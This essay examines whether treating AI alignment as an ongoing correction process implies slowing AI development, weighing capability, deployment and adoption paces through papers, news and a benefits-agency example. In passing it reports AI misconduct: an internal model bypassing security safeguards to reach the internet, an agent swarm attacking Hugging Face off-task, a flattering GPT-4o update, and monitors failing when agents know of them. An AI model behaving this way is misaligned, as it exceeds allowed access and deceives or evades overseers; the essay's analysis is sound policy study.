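# Does treating AI alignment as an ongoing process require slowing AI down?

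## What is being asked, and which pace is meant

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. It remains open whether a system should follow a user's literal instructions, the intention behind them, or the user's preferences, interests or values, which can conflict with one another.

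People also disagree about whose purposes AI should serve. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) distinguishes technical alignment, in which a system does what its operator intends, from sociotechnical alignment, in which the system and the institutions around it serve the public's welfare. For example, a benefits office's software can do what the office intends and still treat claimants unjustly.

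Pace entered the discussion because AI systems change faster than the institutions that oversee them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes politics as moving much more slowly than AI. By his account, AI models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Later in 2026, he and the heads of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for limits on how fast the most advanced systems develop. Their calls raise the question of whether anyone who sees alignment as continuing work that is never finished must also want AI to slow down.

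### Alignment as a property and as a process

On the property view, alignment is a feature that a model has or lacks. It may be very hard to produce and harder to verify, but a developer could in principle establish it once and rely on it afterwards.

On the process view, alignment consists in, or depends on, institutions that keep correcting AI systems. No test before release can permanently settle whether a system is aligned, because its users, uses and surrounding systems keep changing. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes alignment in deployment as "not a state the model enters once". Instead, there is a correction loop in which someone detects a misfit between a system and the people it serves and judges how serious it is, and an institution then decides on a change, makes it and checks the result.

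Holding the process view or the property view does not determine how cautious someone is about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. Großmann reads this demand as a clear case of the property view, in which alignment is solved once and development then resumes, though the demand does not rule out upkeep after the solution. A holder of the process view cannot use the same stopping rule, because on that view alignment is never finished and the pause would last forever. Großmann fears that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay measures that societies need now. He recommends monitoring the effects of AI after deployment, quick joint responses by developers and affected institutions, and repeated review of which uses need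 restricting. His recommendations do not include a general slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities.

### Three paces

"Slowing AI down" can mean slowing any of three things. The first is capability growth, the rate at which the strongest AI systems become able to do more, whether or not anyone outside the company uses them. The second is internal deployment, AI companies' use of their own models, often before release, for tasks such as writing code or running experiments. The third is the release of systems to outside users (public deployment) and their spread among those users (adoption).

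Harm can come from any of these. Adoption alone can multiply it, even if the model does not change. Großmann points out that even a very small failure rate produces many failures once people use a system millions of times. Deployment inside developers carries dangers even before a release. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Capability growth determines which systems developers can deploy.

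The pace of AI capability growth can fall while the pace of adoption rises. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. At the same time, customers were using OpenAI's new Astra model so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier. OpenAI was considering slowing capability growth for safety, but it limited adoption because it was short of computing power.

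Anthropic slowed public deployment while it continued to use its models internally. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. According to Business Standard, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, a family of encryption methods behind two major standards. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from a pause in releases that a developer has stopped using its own models.

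The paces also affect one another. According to The Straits Times, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. So deployment inside a developer can speed up capability growth. Anthropic responded with a 14-day waiting period, intended to slow that growth, during which it will not use a new frontier model to improve future ones.

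Claims about slowing capability growth are hard to check because outsiders can't easily observe that growth. Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research inside the company continued and would make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it. A reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the internet forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had perhaps just finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. We can't tell from the announcement. The postponement is some evidence that capability growth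 slowed, but it is a poor guide to how much.

### What "require" can mean

The claim that a process view requires slowing may be a claim of strict entailment, meaning that nobody can hold the view and reject slowing without self-contradiction. A single coherent counterexample defeats this claim. If AI systems changed once in ten years and institutions corrected their faults within a week, alignment would still depend on continuing correction, so the process view would still be true, but it would give nobody a reason to slow anything. The process view is a claim about what alignment depends on. A conclusion about pace also requires figures for how fast AI changes and how fast institutions respond, which the view does not include.

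The process view more plausibly implies slowing only when combined with other premises. The main factual premise would be that the world is failing a rate condition, which requires correction to be fast enough, relative to change, to keep the uncorrected misfit tolerable. The argument also needs the premise that slowing would help correction catch up, and the moral premise that the harm slowing prevents outweighs the benefits it postpones. If all of these hold, slowing follows. But two people who share the process view can then disagree about slowing without either being confused, because one may doubt a premise about audits or about the value of delayed medicines.

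A person can also accept the factual premise without holding a process view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for slower improvement in capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Someone who holds the property view could ask for the same thing to allow time to finish the verification.

A developer can also commit to act if a condition is met, which leaves open whether the condition holds today. Amodei (2026) does this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes that safe AI is possible, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He favours slowing and opposes stopping, which is consistent with promising to stop in a circumstance that he does not think has arisen. The promise's weakness is that it depends on a belief held inside the company,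 which outsiders cannot inspect. A commitment is more binding when it depends on something measurable and someone outside the company measures it.

Someone who holds the process view as a practical commitment would have to say what evidence would show that correction had fallen behind, and what should happen then. The required response might be to slow AI down or to hire more auditors.

### Ways of limiting pace

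In a staged release, the developer widens access to a system step by step and gathers evidence at each step. A compute cap limits the computing power developers may use to train or run AI systems. A conditional pause halts development or deployment when a stated condition is met and ends when another is met. Accelerationism is the view that nobody should deliberately slow AI progress. Some accelerationists also think governments and companies should speed it up.

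These measures affect different paces. Staged release slows public deployment but leaves a developer free to train stronger models in the meantime. A cap on training compute affects capability growth, while a cap on the computing power used to run models would limit deployment and adoption. A conditional pause can apply to capability growth, deployment or adoption, depending on what it halts.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports Amodei's suggestion that a model whose abilities pass a set threshold should not be trained further or put to use until its safety and security have improved to match. Someone who sees alignment as an ongoing process can accept such a pause, because ending it requires a matching improvement rather than a final solution. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei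 prefers such pauses to compute caps, but that his essay proposes no specific thresholds. Without them, nobody can yet tell how often a pause would start or how long it would last.

### A benefits agency

Suppose a public agency uses an AI assistant to read benefit claims and recommend whether to pay them. Every two months the agency replaces the assistant's model with a newer one. Appeals by claimants and audits of old files can show what a model got wrong, but they take six months to do so.

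If the agency starts using a model in January, it switches to new ones in March, May and July. The first findings about the January model arrive in July and the last at the end of August, when the July model is about to be replaced. Every finding therefore concerns a model that the agency replaced at least four months earlier.

As an invented example, if the assistant handles 10,000 claims a month and wrongly refuses one in fifty, 200 people a month go without money they are owed. If audits take six months, about 1,200 wrongful refusals are undiscovered at any moment. Keeping each model for a year would not by itself change that figure, which depends on the caseload, the error rate and the length of the audits. But the first findings would arrive with six months left to correct the model while it is still in use.

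A successful appeal also shows only that the decision was wrong, not why. Großmann warns against treating a harmful outcome as proof of misalignment, and here the cause may be an outdated income record or the benefit rules themselves. Someone has to find the cause before anyone can choose the right repair, because changing the model does not fix a bad rule.

All three paces affect the agency. Capability growth at its supplier makes new models possible, and the supplier may use each one internally to build the next. The agency controls its own deployment. As long as the supplier keeps older versions available, the agency could skip two out of three upgrades, which would not change the pace of capability growth. It could also keep upgrading but limit the assistant to one type of benefit, so that a new fault would affect fewer people.

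How much the agency would gain from replacing models more slowly depends on whether faults carry over from one model to the next, which the timetable does not show. If the July model misreads part-time earnings in the same way the January model did, a finding from January's files is still useful in July. If each model makes new mistakes, the auditors are documenting faults in software that is no longer used.

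## What process views of alignment claim

Someone who wants the benefits agency to keep auditing its assistant for as long as it uses one might be making any of three claims. The constitutive claim is that alignment is the agency's practice of finding and correcting misfits, so an assistant that nobody checks is not aligned, however well it does. The instrumental claim is that alignment is a good fit between the assistant and the claimants, and that auditing is the way to get that fit and keep it. The epistemic claim is that only auditing can show whether the fit is there, so without it nobody would be entitled to call the assistant aligned, even if it were.

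A training method that produced a lasting fit would refute the instrumental claim, because the agency could then stop auditing and lose nothing. A reliable test for alignment before release would refute the epistemic claim. Neither discovery would refute the constitutive claim, which is about what alignment is, not how to achieve or recognise it.

### Who makes which claim

Travis LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) comes closest to the constitutive claim. LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) who may have different aims or know things the principal does not. By analogy, an AI system can be misaligned because its formal objective is a poor stand-in for what people want, because people cannot see or check what it does, or because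 it serves some of those it affects at the expense of others. Alignment is therefore always relative to somebody and a matter of degree, and LaCroix calls talk of "solving" it a category mistake. He writes that governance is "not an external constraint on alignment but its primary medium". Yet he also describes institutions as managing and reducing misalignment, which makes sense only if misalignment is more than the absence of institutions.

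*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a 2025 forum post, reaches the same conclusion by comparing alignment with marriage, parenting and economic policy, none of which is ever solved. These comparisons support the instrumental claim better than the constitutive one. For example, a marriage takes continual work, but a couple can be happy in a week when neither has worked at it.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and define value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". The process expresses abstract values and puts them into practice in different settings, within the cognitive limits of people and machines, and balances the conflicting demands of different groups. Großmann quotes the definition as close to his own view. However, the definition comes from a literature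 mostly about building systems. McKinlay and colleagues analysed only 85 of the papers in full, after setting aside others, including those that focused on AI governance, and their definition doesn't mention institutions.

Chai (2026) makes the instrumental claim in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, but the institutions are mostly parts of the AI system itself. Developers now commonly train a model on people's rankings of its answers, which Chai compares to keeping order in a city that has police but no property rights. Chai would instead divide an AI system into modules that compete for computing resources. A module that helped to fabricate an answer would lose resources when the answer contradicted the system's stored facts. People would still design the modules, set the rules of competition and watch for drift, and Chai regards this oversight as permanent. Chai advises designing for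 correctability, which requires that people can see the system's state, that drift produces detectable signals, and that the system responds when people adjust it. The same conditions apply to a public agency's correction loop. Chai reports no experiment in which a system built this way behaves better than a conventional one. Because alignment here comes from a system's internal organisation, Chai's position is closer to the property view than the paper's title suggests.

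Two authors make their main claim about safety and treat alignment as only one part of it. Stephen Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), uses "alignment" for the technical work of getting AI systems to serve their operators' goals. He compares this with nuclear technology, where reactors and bombs almost always do what their users want but the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions. Alignment in this sense would be enough only if no catastrophe came from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. He cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the claim that safety is not a property of a model. In a reply to a reader, he adds that developers are probably good enough at alignment already. Casper therefore holds a process view of alignment only if the term covers the fit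 between AI and the public at large. Großmann also concludes that AI safety is an ongoing challenge, though he allows that a single system might meet a narrow specification.

The fullest defence of the epistemic claim is *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, by Varad Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

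B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is the software around it (its instructions, memory and tools, for example) and C is the setting, including the users and whoever oversees the system. Testing M alone cannot determine B while S and C vary. Suppose one clinic passes a question about drug interactions straight to a model and shows the doctor its answer. Another clinic makes the same model ask about allergies and current medicines first, and there it will not commit itself until it has them. The two clinics get different behaviour from identical models.

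Vishwarupe and colleagues had coders score 180 transcripts from three leading models, each in four set-ups. Instructions to help users check answers raised one model to the top score for doing so and had no measurable effect on another. They also examined 16 published benchmarks, and none of the 11 in their main audit scored whether a model helps users check its answers. This is good evidence that claims about a deployed system need data from deployment, but it does not establish that those data must be collected indefinitely. One thorough trial in the clinic might be enough if the model, the software and the patients stayed the same afterwards.

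### Why the work might never end

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, because human values do not provide one fixed target. Even if someone defines a target, he argues, no general method can guarantee that a system will meet it, and meeting it would not be enough to prevent serious harm.

He supports the first claim with an example from debiasing, the removal of stereotypes from language software. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the software's association between "receptionist" and women but kept the one between "queen" and women. Somebody had to decide which association was a stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning. LaCroix adds that the more people a system must serve, the fewer specific preferences they all share, until they share only abstractions such as fairness, which are too vague to build into software.

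Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what the parties must do in every circumstance, either because they cannot foresee them all or because a court could not verify them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI design. LaCroix classes their framework as one that treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, and holds that nobody can write down an AI system's objective completely and correctly. When human contracts have gaps, courts fill them or the parties renegotiate. If an AI system's objective has similar gaps, somebody has to keep filling them, which is a good argument for the instrumental claim. The argument is weaker for narrow systems. LaCroix attributes part of the success of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to its having a precise target and few people with a direct stake in it.

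Disagreement about values does not by itself make alignment endless. Großmann and LaCroix both discuss Gabriel and Keeling, who accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann objects that this moves the problem to defining a fair process, and LaCroix objects that a system may still pursue a poor stand-in for whatever people agree on. Both objections are reasonable, but a fair process could in principle take place once and produce principles that last, so the work would continue only if something changed afterwards.

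Facts can change after an AI system is released. Großmann imagines a system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time. Later, a pathogen emerges that depends on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. No test before release could have caught this, because the pathogen had not yet emerged.

AI can also change the values by which people judge it, which Großmann calls performative target shift. For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may come to accept agents that make more decisions on their own. He offers this as a possibility and does not measure it. According to a summary by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Shen and colleagues' review of over 400 papers describes alignment as bidirectional, meaning that people adapt AI to themselves and themselves to AI, and each adjustment affects the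 other.

This gives institutions a reason to keep checking, but it also makes their checks less trustworthy. Users whose standards have moved towards what a system does will report no misfit. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* describes a case in which users' approval misled a developer. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Positive feedback from users had helped to produce the fault, and many users still rated the flattering version highly, so a correction loop that relied on user ratings alone would have kept it.

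The argument that no general guarantee is available rests partly on mathematics. Großmann cites Agarwal's proof about deciding whether a system meets an alignment requirement on every possible input. For feed-forward networks, a simple kind of neural network, this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. For systems that can carry out any computation, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer every time. These results concern the worst case, and Großmann grants that proofs about restricted systems remain possible. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to get numerical safety guarantees by checking a system against a formal specification and a model of the world. Großmann replies that such a guarantee is only as good as that model.

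Similar results limit correction after release. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that for sufficiently powerful systems, no procedure can always tell, while the system is running, whether an action will cause harm. Kale and colleagues found that monitoring is less reliable when AI agents know about it. LaCroix goes further, arguing that for complex aims nobody can measure the degree of misalignment even in principle, because a reliable measure would give developers a better objective to train on. That may be true of an overall score, but correction doesn't need one, since an auditor can establish that the agency wrongly refused a particular claim without knowing how misaligned the assistant is overall.

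Großmann's third claim depends on the idea that aligned parts can form a harmful whole. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues, separate from the review of bidirectional alignment, with models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. Groups of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models did, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less well. De Marzo and colleagues found that a population of agents can settle on the opposite of the position each would take by default, because the agents conform to one another. As Großmann notes, none of these experiments establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They show that a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a group, which falls short of showing that aligned parts can form a harmful whole.

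He gives a more direct example of a small hacking group whose target runs on unfamiliar software. An AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and helps adapt existing code. A developer might reasonably allow each kind of help, but together they may be enough for a break-in. A tester who examined the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

### A lucky model and a corrected one

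Suppose the agency never audits its assistant or hears appeals, and the assistant happens to decide every claim correctly. Taken strictly, the constitutive claim implies that this assistant is not aligned, which is hard to accept because every claimant receives what the law provides. A defender could reply that the assistant is merely lucky, and that nothing ensures it will cope when the rules change. But that is a worry about fragility, and a model could be robust without any institution. If the assistant would also have correctly applied the new rules, and most others that a legislature might pass, then its decisions are not correct by luck, even though nobody checks them. Auditors would add grounds for trusting the assistant, as in the epistemic claim.

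The constitutive claim is more plausible where there is no independent standard to match. For example, the law settles what a claimant with a given income should receive, but it may not settle how much benefit of the doubt to give someone whose papers are missing. If the right treatment is whatever claimants, officials and the public work out by a procedure they accept, an assistant cannot arrive at it by luck before they have worked it out. After that, the assistant could follow their decision without being observed.

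The assistant in the earlier example wrongly refuses 200 people a month. If reviewers catch every wrongful refusal before the agency sends its decision, claimants do as well as they would with a perfect assistant. The process view is more convincing in this case, because the whole arrangement can reasonably be called aligned even though the model is not.

If the reviewers catch each wrongful refusal a week after the decision, fewer than 50 people at any moment are waiting for money they are owed. With audits that take six months, about 1,200 people are waiting. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the speed of correction. Anyone who equates alignment with a working correction loop therefore still has to say how fast the loop must be to count as working.

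Some errors cannot be corrected. A back payment does not return a home that a claimant lost while waiting. Liron Shapira, a podcast host who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at around one half, raised this problem in a 2026 interview with Casper. He expects that a mistake with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would leave no chance to try again. Casper thinks there will be more room to recover from mistakes, and that most disasters will come from faults somebody knew how to prevent. When an error cannot be corrected, a developer has to get things right beforehand, as the property view has always required.

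### A challenge without end, or of a few decades

Casper argues that humanity will not secure or lose a safe future in one critical moment. If people survive the arrival of transformative AI, he argues, either one coalition will monopolise it or it will spread. He expects it to spread, as earlier technologies did, leaving some powerful systems in the hands of malicious or reckless people. Because no single well-made system can end that danger, he calls for more capacity in government, for transparency and accountability, and for better preparation for disasters.

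In the interview with Shapira, Casper gives the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in April 2022 with strong safeguards. He has found no sign that any online community regularly used it to make sexual images of people without their consent. Stable Diffusion, a comparable system that anyone could download, came out that August, and its training data included a lot of pornography. Openly available image models have since made nonconsensual sexual images easy to produce, so DALL-E 2's safeguards, though they worked, did very little to protect the people depicted.

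Readers of the essay raised two objections. In one, a reader argued that technical alignment is still necessary even if it is not sufficient, and compared it to the equipment of high-security biological laboratories. Inventing that equipment was not a waste of time, even though some laboratories handle dangerous viruses without adequate precautions. Casper agreed that such solutions are good to have, but complained that AI companies give alignment more attention than its usefulness deserves.

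The other objection is to the word "neverending". A commenter argued that the challenge will last a few decades at most, because by then people will have handed control to a more capable successor, either AI systems or enhanced humans. In the commenter's view, greater intelligence can solve most coordination failures, so the successor will not face today's institutional difficulties.

Casper replied that the disagreement depends on whether AI will become so powerful, and so built into society, that human institutions inevitably or desirably lose control and a small regime takes over. He thinks this is unlikely, and warns that people could easily use the belief to justify harmful actions. The commenter answered that institutions would change, as they had with the internet and the spread of democracy, without a small regime taking over. Casper apologised for seeming to suggest that the commenter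 welcomed a loss of human control, but he did not respond to the point about intelligence and coordination. His later remarks to Shapira are relevant to part of that point. He says that the 1960s were an especially dangerous decade for nuclear war, and that surviving them did not make the world safe from it. This is a reason to doubt that getting through one bad period ends a danger, but it doesn't rule out that much more capable minds could end it.

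Even if the commenter is right, people will have to correct AI systems during the decades before any handover, and all current decisions about how fast to develop AI fall within that period. The handover itself is harder to fit into a process view, because people who have given up control cannot correct their successors afterwards. They would need to know in advance that the successors share their aims.

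### What the authors say about pace

Most of these authors do not recommend changing the speed of AI development. Großmann's recommendations do not include a general slowdown, and LaCroix does not call for slowing down either. His "scaling hypothesis" is that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, as people deploy them more widely and as the people affected become more diverse. This hypothesis concerns how widespread and capable AI is, so a society that reached the same point slowly could find alignment just as hard.

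Chai doesn't discuss the pace of AI either, though one of the paper's examples involves the pace of change. Chai attributes the 2008 financial crisis to institutions that failed to adapt to new products such as derivatives. Slower financial innovation or quicker regulators might have helped. McKinlay and colleagues' definition doesn't specify a rate, and an ongoing process can be fast or slow.

Casper complains in the essay that progress in alignment can speed AI up, but does not call for a slowdown. One reader thought the essay described the right frame of mind for anyone who believes that survival depends on a fairly long pause, at least in research that could lead AI to improve itself rapidly. The reasoning is that a long pause would need institutions to maintain it. This gives no reason to think that people who want lasting institutions must also want a pause.

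By 2026 Casper was explicitly in favor of slowing AI down. He told Shapira that he would welcome a treaty to pause the development of superintelligence, would settle for any slowdown, and would gladly slow AI development tenfold for the foreseeable future if he ruled the world. He would do this by putting more requirements on AI companies, limiting their resources, taxing them and making them liable for harm. He also acknowledged the counterargument that mistakes with weaker systems may do less damage than the same mistakes made later, just as a climber whose equipment is going to fail is better off if it fails near the ground.

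His wish to slow AI does not follow from his belief that keeping it safe is endless work. He compares that work to controlling crime, which no society expects to finish, and a permanent need for police is not in itself a reason to slow anything down. The comparison supports slowing only if, as he also told Shapira, the risk in any given year is higher while people are still getting used to a technology that is developing and spreading fast.

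## The argument from process to slowing, premise by premise

Casper's case for slowing AI depends on how dangerous the present period is. Someone who sees alignment as continuing work could instead argue from the speed of that work. The argument has six premises:

1. Alignment depends on a working correction loop.
2. The loop works only if corrections follow changes in AI within a tolerable lag.
3. At present or expected rates, AI changes faster than institutions can correct it, so the lag is or will become intolerable.
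4. Nobody can speed correction up enough to prevent this.
5. Slowing AI is possible and would narrow the gap between change and correction.
6. The harm that slowing avoids outweighs the cost of delay.

Therefore, governments or developers should limit the pace of AI.

The first premise is the process view. The second arguably follows from it, because a correction that comes too late doesn't work. If the benefits agency's audits took fifty years, nobody would say that the agency was correcting its assistant. The tolerable lag depends on what goes wrong in the meantime. Premises 3 to 5, on rates, speeding up correction and the effects of slowing, are factual claims that people can test without agreeing on what alignment is. The last premise is largely a value judgement.

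*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a mathematical model in which alignment needs upkeep. If people put constant effort into oversight, and the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can check stays constant, alignment settles at a steady level. If people abandon oversight while a gap remains, alignment decays exponentially. The process view is therefore true in the model, but steady effort is enough as long as the gap does not grow. The paper predicts that growing computing power will widen the gap.

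### The factual premises

Amodei believes that AI has advanced much faster since summer 2026 because AI systems increasingly help build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also cites a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the attack had nothing to do with their task. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who expects significantly riskier models every couple of weeks and fears that protective measures may not keep up.

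Others doubt that progress is about to speed up. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accuses the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Another sceptic, Giansiracusa, sees no cause for concern and says that progress may or may not accelerate. The July attack shows only that control failed once. Showing that faults are accumulating faster than people correct them would require figures for both rates.

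Even if the models stay the same, their use can spread faster than people can correct the problems it causes. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on the fact that submitting hundreds of comments, applications or filings takes a lot of work. AI reduces that work so much that submissions can overwhelm offices set up to handle only what people could produce themselves.

Correction may be hard to speed up because parts of it depend on people. According to Großmann, automated monitors can flag suspicious behaviour for human review, which catches more of it but is difficult to scale. Amodei complains that political institutions are slow too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* adds that when people check AI to keep it aligned, they also produce training data that makes later agents more capable. If developers train on auditors' findings, hiring more auditors speeds up change as well as correction.

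AI can also help with correction. thezvi quotes an observer who used to think slowing AI was pointless, but was shocked by how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers. He concluded that an extra six months might now be decisive. His observation weakens the claim that correction cannot speed up, but it also supports slowing AI, because each month of delay now allows more research. How much AI can speed up correction depends on the slowest step in the loop. For example, software might read the agency's old files in a day, but a legislature would still have to change a bad benefit rule.

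Whether slowing AI is possible depends partly on whether the aim is to slow deployment or capability growth. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that no lab did, and *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that all current efforts to slow development have failed. That conclusion is too pessimistic about deployment. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls stopped access to two Anthropic models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. Capability growth is harder to slow, partly because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs for which slowing down alone would be too risky, while *Are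 we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) questions whether racing is in a state's own interest.

A slowdown can also fail to help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during which risk falls because research adds protection. To work, the pause has to begin before risk passes a set ceiling, last long enough to protect development when it resumes, and fit within the available lead. In one case, even an immediate pause would have needed 35.5 months of research, but the lead allowed only 12.

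Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would have companies put more resources into operational excellence, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Developers would do all of this work, which would help people detect faults and repair models. But if courts and public agencies are the slow part of the loop, they would also have to use the extra time.

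### Weighing harm against delay

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Two people could agree on how many disasters a year's delay would prevent and how many patients would die waiting, and still disagree about whether to accept the delay, because one might think it worse to cause a harm than to postpone a benefit while the other might only count deaths.

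They also have to compare slowing with other remedies. Suppose the agency paid claimants provisionally while it considered their appeals. Audits would still take six months and new models would still arrive every two months, but people who appealed a wrongful refusal would no longer be left without money, so the agency could tolerate a longer lag. Großmann's call for more resilient institutions has a similar purpose. Slowing gets credit only for preventing the harm that would remain after less burdensome measures like these.

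Someone who gives each of the three factual premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all three are true at only about 51 per cent. The premises are not really independent, though, because the same AI tools affect both how fast correction can go and how much a delay would achieve. Whether even odds justify a slowdown is another value judgement, since people often insure themselves against far less likely losses.

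### Three worlds without a reason to slow

The process view does not entail slowing AI down, because there are at least three ways slowing can be unnecessary even if alignment depends on timely correction. In each case below, there are no other reasons to slow down, such as mass unemployment.

AI might improve slowly without anyone slowing it down. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They add that progress would still be slow if each equal gain in capability took several times as much compute as the last, and that the current approach may reach its limits by the end of the decade. If the agency's supplier produced a new model only every three years, the first audit findings would arrive with thirty months left to act on them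 before the next model. Adoption would also have to be slow for auditors to keep up. Genewein and colleagues expect today's AI abilities to become much cheaper even if the strongest models stop improving, so offices could still install AI systems faster than auditors could check them.

In another world, models still arrive every two months but audits keep up. Software rereads every refused claim and officials check the doubtful ones, so an audit takes half a month. The agency then has about 100 undiscovered wrongful refusals at any moment, rather than 1,200, and it learns of a model's faults while still using it. If the supplier releases models twice as often, the auditing software improves too and audits take a quarter of a month. Slowing the supplier would help claimants very little. This world is possible only if the auditing software does not make the same mistakes as the assistant.

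In the remaining world, slowing keeps people from getting the information they need to correct the system. Suppose that only appeals can reveal the assistant's faults, and the agency suspends it for a year. The assistant would not wrongly refuse anyone during that year, but there would be no appeals to reveal its faults, so it would return with the same ones. A permanent suspension would prevent the harm by removing the assistant rather than correcting it.

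Amodei's account of 2023 resembles this last world. He thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In his example the models lacked capability rather than use, but either way people would have waited without learning what they needed. He believes today's models offer plenty to learn from.

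### Halting without a process view

The case for slowing AI down does not require the process view either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand for a halt until alignment is solved fits the property view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a halt because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. A later pause could therefore come too late. This reasoning does not depend on whether alignment is a property or a process.

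*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would allow the halt to end once humanity has justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause a catastrophe. Narrow systems for biology and medicine could continue in the meantime. A Google DeepMind safety researcher quoted by thezvi gives another reason that fits the property view: people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. The researcher wants the option of a coordinated slowdown until they can.

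The two views favour different kinds of slowdown. A complete halt makes sense if the aim is to verify alignment, and it ends when somebody has verified it. Letting correction keep up may only require slower development, but the slowdown has to last until institutions become faster.

### What does follow

Anyone who holds the process view and wants AI to be aligned does take on three commitments from the first two premises. If alignment requires correction within a tolerable lag, they have to measure the lag. They also have to state in advance how much lag is too much, because otherwise the measurement can't show that correction has fallen behind. Finally, they have to keep an effective remedy available, because learning that correction has fallen behind is no use if nobody can do anything about it.

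Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how far AI automates AI research, a modest measure that they think could be disproportionately useful. This would show whether change was speeding up, but not whether faults were being corrected quickly enough to keep up. To find that out, the agency would have to record how long it takes to find and repair each fault after it installs a model.

An average could mislead, because the agency might take a month to repair faults that affect pensioners and a year to repair those that affect the self-employed. McKinlay and colleagues call for methods of assessing misalignment separately for each group with a stake in a system. Some faults also give no signal. Chai considers silent drift worse than misalignment from the start, because people may not notice it until too late. So a short recorded lag may only mean that auditors are missing the faults that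 take longest to find.

People should set the threshold in advance because they are tempted to move it afterwards. An agency that defines "too slow" after seeing its own figures can choose a definition that lets it pass. Großmann similarly wants people to assess misalignment against targets fixed beforehand, much as negligence law judges an action by what someone could have known at the time.

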